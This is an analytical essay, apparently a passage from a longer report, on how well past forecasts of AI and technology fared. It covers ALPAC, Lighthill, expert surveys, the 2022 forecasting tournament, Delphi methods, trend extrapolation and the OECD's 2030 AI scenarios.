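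The committee relied on tests of existing programs. Readers of unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. One project had tried correcting the output by hand, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. Translators were also plentiful. The employment service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

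The committee was right for about fifty years if the test is fluent translation of general text, but for a much shorter time if the translation only has to be useful, since the US Air Force began using the Systran program for Russian in 1970. Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that one of the committee's samples of poor output came from a precursor of Systran. He agrees that the output was poor, but criticizes the committee for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies.

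Lost funding probably explains little of the delay in achieving fluent machine translation. Hutchins finds that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, which may have helped its own forecast come true. But research continued elsewhere, including the Canadian work that produced METEO, a system for translating weather bulletins, and nobody achieved fluent machine translation of general text before neural networks.

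Britain's review covered the whole of AI. The AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that the Science Research Council wanted help with grant applications and turned to James Lighthill, a famous specialist in fluid dynamics. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), written after two months of reading and correspondence, Lighthill looked 25 years ahead and refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. The council published his report in 1973.

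| Lighthill's view in 1972 | By 1997 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose programs "as remote as ever" | still remote | one model can handle most subjects |
| Handwriting recognition "completely out of reach" | banks used it to read cheques | routine |
| Money spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted" | dictation software on sale | routine |
| Best chess programs at county-club level | a computer beat the world champion | far stronger than any person |

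Some of these views describe the field as it was in 1972, and Lighthill expected progress on particular practical problems. His main forecast, that general-purpose programs would not arrive, was right. Some of the scientists who had written to him made much less accurate forecasts. They thought that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines could be more intelligent than people by 2000.

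Lighthill's explanation has proved less accurate. He thought that programs succeeded only when people built detailed knowledge of a subject into them, because a general program would have to search an explosively growing number of combinations. This fairly described chess programs up to 1997. But the cheque readers used neural networks that had learned from examples, and today's models learn from enormous amounts of text. Anyone who extended Lighthill's reasoning past 2000, which he declined to do, would have been badly wrong.

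### How optimistic was the field?

Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI, tracked down many of the original predictions, and dated the peak of optimism to 1956–73. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far more intelligent than any person to about 1994. Institutions made similar forecasts, such as an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would be able to do much military thinking on their own by about 1980.

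Other famous examples are weaker evidence than they seem. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs involving rough surroundings or face-to-face contact.

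A 1972 poll by Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, is a better guide to ordinary opinion. Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. About 27 percent said 20 years or less, 32 percent said between 20 and 50 years, and 42 percent said longer. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) puts the median at 50 years, or 2022, which was further away than the median in almost every later survey.

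Michie's poll offered widely spaced options, so the true median may have been earlier. If the 32 percent were evenly spread between 20 and 50 years, the median was about 42 years, or 2014. Whether the forecast has come true depends on definitions. Current models outperform most adults on written tests in most subjects, but Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its staff on any task drawn from its own work. Even so, an error of even fifteen years is small for a forecast made half a century ahead. But this is only one forecast, and more than a quarter of Michie's respondents were at least thirty years too early.

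*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Of the 62 from experts, 21 (34 percent) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39 percent) from journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed had looked about as far ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped. They blame a lack of feedback, since an expert who predicts AI in twenty years must wait most of a career to learn whether the prediction was right. The data also did not support a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

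Their collection is a poor sample of the field. Muehlhauser traced about 70 percent of a version of it to three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Grace counted only eleven predictions from before 1980 apart from Michie's poll. Public statements also tend to be more optimistic than survey answers. Finally, people who keep predicting human-level AI in twenty years can eventually be right. Someone who said this in 2005 was predicting it in 2025, which no longer seems unreasonable.

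### What machine-learning researchers expected

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, all of whom had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Besides human-level AI, they asked about 32 milestones, to get forecasts that would come due soon enough to grade. Grace repeated the questions in the summer of 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded both sets of answers. The table uses his grades, with later results for the two mathematical milestones.

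| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no single right answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
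| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 | not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | not by 2023 |

Alexander found that the 2016 researchers' forecasts were too early about as often as too late, and their record still looks respectable in 2026. Of the 32 milestones, 28 had median forecasts of 2026 or earlier, so if the forecasts were well calibrated, at least 14 of those 28 should have happened by the end of 2026. Alexander counted 11 by 2023, although his second table leaves out two of them. Since then, computer voices have become hard to tell from human ones, and machine translation has become at least as good as a fluent amateur's, so the total is probably near or above 14.

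The researchers' large errors were in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student had scored 90. That was 26 years earlier than the median forecast from 2016. The milestone for journal-quality theorems came about forty years early, though a strict grader might not count it yet, because the full question also required machines to choose the theorems themselves.

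Respondents' answers about human-level AI were much less coherent. When Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2061, but when she asked the same about every occupation, it was 2138. Alexander concludes that many respondents had no settled view and came up with a date on the spot.

He judged the 2022 survey harshly, noting that nine milestones had come early and none late. But none could have been late in 2023, because the earliest median forecast was 2024. Better evidence that the forecasts were too slow is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of coming so early. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones would have come that early. Some of the nine had even happened before the survey, so respondents may have assumed that the questions meant something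 harder. That does not explain the five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey ended, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. Half of the 32 medians from 2022 fall in 2027, which will allow a fairer test.

In the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone's forecast date moved three years later. The researchers were partly repeating the same number of years until each milestone, as the Japanese panels did with cancer metastasis. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in 2019, researchers who had also been surveyed in 2016 moved many milestones earlier but moved human-level AI later, from 2062 to 2076. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for human-level AI, 13 years earlier than researchers had given the year before.

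Some forecasts also can't be graded after they come due. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median answer was 21.5 percent at the time, and the median forecast for five years later was 40 percent. The deadline passed in 2023, but there is no accepted way to measure either figure.

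### The tournament of 2022

A median date gives little indication of how surprised a forecaster should be by the outcome. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt collected probabilities in a 2021 forecasting contest. His forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 percent on MATH, a test made of competition math problems, by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The best model scored about 50 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected the best score to rise from 44 to 57.1 percent, but it reached 67.5 percent.

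The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts on AI, climate, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants answered 172 questions over four stages, first alone and then in groups, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

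By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
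| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The biggest surprise was AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's systems missed gold by one point in 2024. In July 2025, models from DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

One event with a 2.3 percent chance doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong, since such events should happen about once in 43 times. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' chance of seeing all of them would have been:

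0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' would put it at 1 in 500. The results were not independent, because better language models helped with all four. But the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3 percent by the superforecasters' estimates and 8.6 percent by the experts'. Both groups clearly underestimated how quickly models would improve.

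Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the AI specialists generally gave somewhat nearer dates for AI capabilities. Their accuracy may reflect a tendency to expect rapid progress in their own field rather than a better understanding of AI. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters on climate technology, where they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

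Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The typical participant still did worse than two naive baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, but no evidence that it beat the trend baseline. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which suited these baselines, but assuming no change would have failed badly on the AI tests.

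Neither group has a dependable advantage on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in Steinhardt's next contest, for 2023, experts underestimated progress even more than the other forecasters did. Metaculus forecasters have also had more trouble with AI than with other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 Metaculus questions in which the forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points overall but by only 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI.

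These samples are small. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Accuracy on the 38 questions also was not associated with any particular view of the long-term risks, so we can't use the results to decide whose forecasts for 2050 to believe.

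### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Progress since mid-2025 has made the 2022 forecasts look even more cautious. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at that year's Olympiad (AFP, 2026, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*).

AI systems have also quickly beaten tests designed to resist them. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people could solve but on which leading models scored below 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). A survey that takes six months to design and publish could miss nearly all of a change like this.

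In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished problems that yield to steady work from problems that need a new insight, and thought the timing of insights very hard to predict. Their examples were the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, and the question of whether P equals NP in computer science. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). P versus NP is still open. Armstrong and Sotala were right that nobody could predict the date of such a proof. They offered this as a reason to widen the uncertainty around AI timelines, but many readers took the poor record of past predictions as a reason to expect AI later.

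### Did the direction of error really change?

Part of the change comes from whose forecasts people remember. The famous predictions of the 1960s came from a few enthusiasts, while ALPAC and Lighthill were cautious. But RAND's anonymous panel also gave dates for translation and IQ tests that were far too early, so the optimism wasn't limited to those enthusiasts. It had faded by 1972, when most of Michie's respondents expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years.

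The best check is to compare forecasts of the same achievement. In his 1957 talk, Simon also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. On a generous reading, this could be said to have happened in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. On a stricter reading, it didn't happen until the mid-2020s, so Simon's date was between 29 and almost 60 years too early. The researchers of 2016 set a somewhat higher bar, and their date was about forty years too late. The difference in wording is too small to explain why one forecast was too early and the other too late.

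The reversal doesn't extend to machines that act in the physical world. The 2016 researchers' forecasts for folding laundry were too early, and so were companies' forecasts for driving. In 2016 Ford promised a fleet of cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021, but in 2022 it shut down the venture developing their software. The tournament's superforecasters were also too early on climate, so their late forecasts on AI did not come from a general reluctance to expect change.

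Benchmarks may exaggerate how much recent forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress. Their designers pick tasks that current models fail and that a computer can mark, and developers then work on those tasks. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, because models reach the top scores, and that test questions have leaked into training data. A panel is therefore more likely to predict progress too late when it forecasts benchmark scores than when it forecasts useful work. Leaked answers can't account for the Olympiad, which sets new problems every year, or for the Riemann hypothesis, which had no known proof to leak.

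## How surveys, panels, scenarios and trend extrapolation compare

The graded forecasts differ in method, but also in subject, period and scoring. In the table, "too early" means the forecast date came before the event. The last column shows whether the forecasts could be used to test calibration.

| Forecast | Method | Years ahead | Measure | Result | Direction of error | Tests calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
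| RAND automation panel, 1964 | Delphi survey | typically 20 | timing error | 17 years (median of 11 arrivals) | too early | roughly |
| US automation commission, 1966 | expert panel with trend data | 10 | error in total employment | 3.2% | too high | no |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | authors' judgement | 33 | share that came true | 45–49% | too early | roughly |
| CIRP engineers, about 1970 | Delphi survey | 10–20 | main forecasts true on time | none of 3 | too early | roughly |
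| Japanese surveys, 1971–92 | Delphi survey | up to 30 | realization rate | about 70%, mostly partial | varies by field | roughly |
| STAR21, 1992 | expert panels | 15–30 | share about right | one-third | too early | no |
| Korean survey, 1994 | Delphi survey | up to 20 | realization rate | 72% (42% in full) | unclear | roughly |
| *2025*, 1990s | single scenario | about 30 | automation statements that came true | 5 of 12 | too early | no |
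| Military forecasts for 2020 | mixed | 20–30 | average truth score | 0.76 | not measured | no |
| BLS job projections, 2008–18 | model with analysts' adjustments | 10 | error compared with assuming no change | 7% smaller | too little change | no |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | expert labels and a statistical model | 10–20 | variation in job growth explained | 2.4% | unclear so far | not before 2033 |
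| Machine-learning researchers, 2016 | one-round survey | up to 50 | milestone dates | about as many early as late | too early on physical tasks, too late on mathematics | yes |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | individual and group forecasts | up to 3 | average chance given to four AI results that happened | 10–25% | too late | yes |

Only the last two exercises collected full probabilities for events that graders could date. The exercises marked "roughly" produced only median dates or odds in words, so graders can't check whether events the experts gave a 10 percent chance happened 10 percent of the time.

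### Do repeated rounds make a Delphi survey more accurate?

RAND tested the Delphi method on questions whose answers the researchers already knew. In Dalkey's *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (1969), students in California estimated figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, then saw the group's median and quartiles and could change their answers. The second round made the median more accurate for 89 questions and less accurate for 51, and left it unchanged for 80. The average improvement was small.

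Dalkey traced much of the gain to the people who didn't change their minds. They tended to start closer to the truth, while people whose guesses were further off moved towards the group. For example, if the true figure is 100 and half the group guesses 110 while the other half guesses 150, the average is 130. If the first half keeps its guess and the second half moves to 130, the average falls to 120. This works only if the people who hold firm know more than the others, which is less certain when the question is about a machine that nobody has built.

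The students' answers also converged more than their accuracy justified. How far they moved depended much more on their distance from the median than on their distance from the truth. In two experiments, Dalkey asked for ranges instead of single numbers, and the combined distribution was three times as wide as the spread of single answers. This is further evidence that the quartiles of a Delphi survey understate the uncertainty.

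In a controlled test, a group whose members saw one another's reasons did no better than a group that saw only the numbers. In 1964, RAND's automation panel exchanged arguments about when a machine would score above 150 on an IQ test, and the last round moved its predicted date further from the truth.

### RAND's attack on its own method

RAND later published a much harsher assessment, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which advised governments and companies to drop Delphi until experiments had validated it. Sackman had timed himself as a panelist in a Canadian study and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. He told the study's director that he had no confidence in such quick judgements.

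He also thought most Delphi questions were too vague to grade. One of his examples was the question of when "mass information utilities" will become commonplace. The answer could fall anywhere from the sixteenth century to the twenty-first, depending on whether the respondent thinks of printed books, telephones, television or home computers. Asking experts afterwards whether a forecast had come true would only check one opinion against another.

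That objection fits the Japanese surveys, where two sources give very different realization rates for the 1977 forecasts. But Sackman went too far when he wrote that accuracy "can not be measured for most Delphi items". Graders can check whether a machine passes an IQ test, and for machine translation they can give several dates and say what each one requires. Sackman had read about 150 of the several hundred Delphi studies, and he conceded that he had not proved most of them unreliable.

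Both Dalkey and Sackman cited a doctoral study by Campbell, who had asked graduate students to forecast 16 economic indices. Dalkey reported that the Delphi groups were more accurate than groups that could use any method they liked for 13 indices, and less accurate for two. Sackman objected that the Delphi forecasts were not substantially different from simple extrapolation. Both can be right, since Delphi may be a good way to combine people's opinions without improving on extrapolation.

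### Later evidence on rounds

Later experiments mostly favour Delphi over simpler group methods. Rowe and Wright (1999) found in their review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, that Delphi did better than averaging people's separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. They found no consistent evidence that it beat other structured procedures.

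These results may not apply to forecasts of distant inventions. *BARD* (2020), a paper on structured group reasoning, limits the review's conclusion to short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities. Rowe and Wright also warn that laboratory versions often differ from the original method in the participants' expertise and the feedback they receive.

Japan's tenth survey, conducted in 2014, covered 932 technology topics. Yokoo and Koshiba found that the second round moved the forecast date for technical success later for 22 percent of topics and earlier for 6 percent. The spread of forecasts narrowed for 41 percent of topics for technical success and 57 percent for use in society.

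People reconsidering their answers accounted for only some of these changes, because only 1,933 of the 4,309 first-round participants answered again. Yokoo and Koshiba compared the first-round answers of participants who left with those of participants who stayed, and found that the median dates for technical success differed by more than a year for about half the topics. Small group sizes explain much of this, since only about a tenth of the topics showed a statistically significant difference. Still, the choice of respondents may affect a forecast more than surveying them a second time does.

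The dates were also less precise than they looked. For 65 percent of the topics, the first-round median for technical success was exactly 2020 or 2025. Respondents seem to have been choosing between "in about five years" and "in about ten". A second round that moves such a date by two or three years can't correct an error as large as the one RAND's automation panel made.

Repeated rounds can also obscure a minority view that turns out to be correct. A few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some respondents to a Japanese survey suggested that progress might come early, but the consensus did not reflect their view. The organisers of the 2014 survey based their main analysis on the first round, partly to preserve such views.

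### Expert panels

Dalkey also compared questionnaires with face-to-face discussion. Questionnaires gave the more accurate answer to 13 of 20 questions and discussion to the other seven, a difference that chance could easily explain. The evidence on groups that agree on a forecast through discussion is still mixed, according to *Forecasting: theory and practice* (2020). Discussion can help when it has a clear structure. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), people judged whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. After feedback and discussion, 80 percent moved towards the correct answer.

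The historical panels had such different tasks that their results are weak evidence about panels in general. The Army's STAR21 committees were usually too optimistic. The forecasts of the 1966 automation commission and ALPAC, the committee that reviewed machine translation the same year, held up much better over the following decade. ALPAC had tests of working programs, and the commission had decades of productivity figures. STAR21 and RAND's survey tried to predict when a long list of machines that did not yet exist would arrive, which neither 1966 panel attempted.

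A panel's consensus also does not show how confident its members were. The 1966 commissioners were right to expect no sharp rise in productivity, but they did not say how likely they thought one was, so a later grader cannot tell whether they were too confident.

### Why scenarios resist grading

Suppose an agency describes four possible futures and one of them broadly happens. Unless the agency gave probabilities, nobody can tell whether it thought that future had a 5 percent or a 60 percent chance. Probabilities would help, but each exercise produces only one outcome, so testing calibration would take dozens of exercises. The four probabilities also need not add up to 100 percent, because something else could happen.

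Scenarios are harder to grade fairly when they are more detailed. If a scenario contains five independent statements and each has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. A grader who requires the whole scenario to come true will probably fail it. Grading each statement separately is fairer, but it ignores how the statements fit together.

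In *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios*, Washida and Yahata (2020) tried to measure accuracy by asking 262 people in Japan in 2019 to rate 20 scenarios written between 2006 and 2014. Two of the four sets of scenarios used horizon scanning, which means collecting early hints of change that lie outside current trends and building scenarios from them. On average, 40.3 and 42.7 percent of respondents agreed that the scenarios in those two sets were accurate, compared with 24.9 and 30.8 percent for the two sets that used more conventional methods.

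The choice of scenarios could explain this gap. One conventional set came from a Japanese government agency and described life around 2025, so respondents judged it about six years early. It included cities lined with towers more than 1,000 metres high. The horizon-scanning sets included safer statements, such as a widening income gap and rising nationalism. Washida was the lead author of a publication on one of those sets, and students at his business school wrote the other. Washida and Yahata acknowledge that the study was small and that researchers still disagree about how to define predictive value.

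Public agreement is also a poor substitute for checking what happened. If 40 percent of people agree that a scenario has come true, that doesn't mean 40 percent of the scenario has come true, or that the next one has a 40 percent chance of doing so.

### Trend extrapolation

The best like-for-like comparison of expert and trend forecasts covers energy costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues took six technologies whose future costs experts had earlier estimated as ranges. They made trend forecasts using only the data available in past years, then compared both kinds of forecast with actual costs in 2019. The trend forecasts had medians closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often.

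Both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology, the opposite of RAND's error in 1964. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (2021) similarly reports that wind power became cheaper much faster than experts had predicted in 2015. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* cautions that the six-technology comparison covered only one period and a group of related technologies. Government support helped many of them at once, so the six results are not independent tests.

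Meng and colleagues used two rules. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. If each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent and production doubles every three years, cost falls by about 7 percent a year under both rules. If doubling then takes six years, the annual fall shrinks to less than 4 percent under Wright's law but stays at about 7 percent under Moore's law.

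*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six trend extrapolation rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of many technologies grows at a fairly steady rate.

A trend can also produce its own range of uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond (2015) treat Moore's law as a steady fall in cost with random yearly shocks that accumulate. In the simplest version of this model, if σ is the typical size of a yearly shock to the logarithm of cost, and the forecaster has *m* yearly changes to learn from, the typical error *t* years ahead is:

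σ√(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The *t* inside the square root comes from future shocks, and *t*²/*m* comes from misjudging the trend. With ten yearly changes and shocks of about 10 percent, a ten-year forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of about 2.2. Researchers can test such ranges on old data, which they can't do with a median date alone.

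Extrapolating a trend requires a long enough record of the right quantity, and the pace can still change, as American productivity growth did after 1973. A cost trend also doesn't show when a machine will be able to do a new task. Computers became cheap, as the engineers who forecast the automatic factory had expected, but factories still had to employ machinists.

People who see past figures tend to extend them, even when the figures are wrong. Sackman describes a 1938 study in which people predicted the next year's membership of the American Communist Party. With no information, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to a million. With correct figures for the previous five years, it ran from 33,000 to 38,000. A group that saw figures five times too high agreed almost as closely, on 160,000 to 180,000.

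*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a newer approach that combines expert judgement with historical data. Experts rated how complex a technology was and how much each installation needed customising, and researchers matched those ratings to the past cost trends of similar technologies. In tests on wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent.

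### How much of the difference is due to method?

Two other comparisons each tested different methods on the same subject, and experts did not do better in either. Bishop and Carter's simple trend predicted the mix of American jobs better than the BLS did, although the 1980 recession made the trend look more accurate than it otherwise would have. In the 2022 tournament, the typical participant did worse than a rule that extended current trends. But these comparisons, like the energy study, mostly concern quantities with years of past data, and no similar data existed for household robots in 1964.

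Mullins's comparison is harder to interpret because the trend forecasts may have done better than the expert surveys due to differences in subject. She applied the same test to both, so differences in grading can't explain the result.

Forecasts can even err in opposite directions depending on the topic. The same superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, using the same method, expected AI progress too late and cheap hydrogen too early. The effect of the time horizon is less clear, because Mullins's results differ from those of Fye and colleagues.

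How forecasts are graded can affect their scores as much as the forecasting method does. Giving partial credit raises the score of Kahn and Wiener's list by 25 points and that of the early Japanese surveys by 53. By comparison, the gap between trends and expert surveys in Mullins's study is 32 points. We can therefore learn almost nothing about which method is better by comparing a realization rate from one study with a success rate from another.

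### Can a survey be useful if its dates are wrong?

A forecast's eventual accuracy matters if clients act on its date or number, though Hines argues that in a sense it doesn't, because clients act soon after receiving the forecast. In 1991 a Japanese government report predicted that the country's personal communications market would be worth about $5 billion in 2010, even with a breakthrough. The market for personal mobile phones had passed $20 billion by 2005. Washida and Yahata count this among the forecasting failures that seriously harmed Japan, because many Japanese companies had to leave the phone market early.

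A survey can also help people agree on a plan. Dalkey found that groups accepted Delphi results more readily than agreements they had reached by more direct means. He added that the procedure gives results an air of objectivity that "may or may not be spurious", so a poorly supported forecast date may persuade people more than it should.

A better defence is that experts may know the order in which technologies will arrive even if they don't know the dates. Nine of the RAND automation panel's forecasts allow a rough test, if each development is dated by its first working version. They range from legal search to a brain–computer link and include the forecast that automation would displace a quarter of the workforce. By late 2026, the order was known for 33 of the 36 possible pairs, and the panel had 25 of them right. Six of its eight errors involve the forecast about displaced workers, and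 the other two involve rapid transit.

The panel put 76 percent of the pairs in the right order, which is much better than its record on dates, though nine forecasts are a small sample and the pairs are not independent. An official could reasonably have used the survey to decide that computerised legal search needed attention before household robots, but would have been wrong to plan for mass unemployment among office workers in 1975.

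## What governments and international bodies now forecast for AI

As of late 2026, the main official outlooks on AI are sets of scenarios without probabilities. Dated and numerical forecasts come mostly from researchers, forecasting specialists and people who run AI laboratories. Many of them use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they rarely mean the same thing by it.

### The OECD's four paths to 2030

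The OECD has published the most precise official scenarios. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed evidence up to October 2025, interviewed nine specialists in computer science or robotics, and revised the scenarios after comments from an OECD expert group.

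One measure of AI's abilities uses nine indicators, from language to robotics, each scored from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. If progress accelerates, systems would reach 5 on seven indicators by 2030 and 4 on the two physical ones.

The other measure is the length of task that an AI system can finish in at least half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Hobbs and colleagues extended recent trends to mid-2030, using a different doubling rule for each scenario.

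| Scenario | Doubling of task length | Software | Mathematics | Simulated robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | once more, then stops | 4 hours | 3 hours | 3 minutes |
| Slows | each takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 17 days | 1 hour |
| Continues | steady, about every 7 months for software | 24 days | over a month | 2 days |
| Accelerates | each takes 10% less time than the last | over a month | over a month | over a month |

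The "days" in the table are much longer than working days. The stalled figure of four hours implies that software tasks stood at about two hours in autumn 2025. Doubling that every seven months for the 57 months to July 2030 gives 2 × 2^(57/7), or about 565 hours. That is about 24 days of 24 hours each, or about 14 weeks for a person working 40 hours a week.

The rule for acceleration can't be taken literally for long. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 percent less time, infinitely many doublings would take only 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months, and task length would become infinite in the summer of 2031. By mid-2030 there would have been about 16 doublings, enough to turn two hours into more than 60 working years, so it is sensible to stop counting at "over a month".

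Part of the stalled scenario was out of date when it appeared. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the Government Office for Science (2026) cites measurements by the research group METR, which found that AI could complete software tasks of about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper. That is three times the length the stalled scenario gives for 2030. In the same scenario, AI can manage only some university-level mathematics, but by November 2025 DeepSeek's model had outscored the best student on the Putnam exam. The scenario's low figures for robots could still prove right.

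The trend may also be steeper than the OECD assumed. METR's figure for task length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Two data points give only a crude measure of a trend, and the Government Office for Science warns that success on half of a set of software tasks doesn't imply similar independence elsewhere. But even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, task length would reach about 2,000 hours, a full working year, by mid-2030. That is well beyond the scenario in which progress merely continues.

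Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities because they thought the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four futures. The abilities that the nine specialists they interviewed expected by 2030 match the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, but all nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, and some doubted that AI would match people even within decades. Hobbs and colleagues also asked when, if ever, AI would exceed people at most things with little or no human input. They report wide disagreement and low confidence, but no dates.

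### Three reports, one circle of experts

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit on AI safety, covers the same range. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The law firm Wiggin quotes the report's conclusion that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. Another law firm, Trowers & Hamlins, notes that its four scenarios draw on the OECD's analysis.

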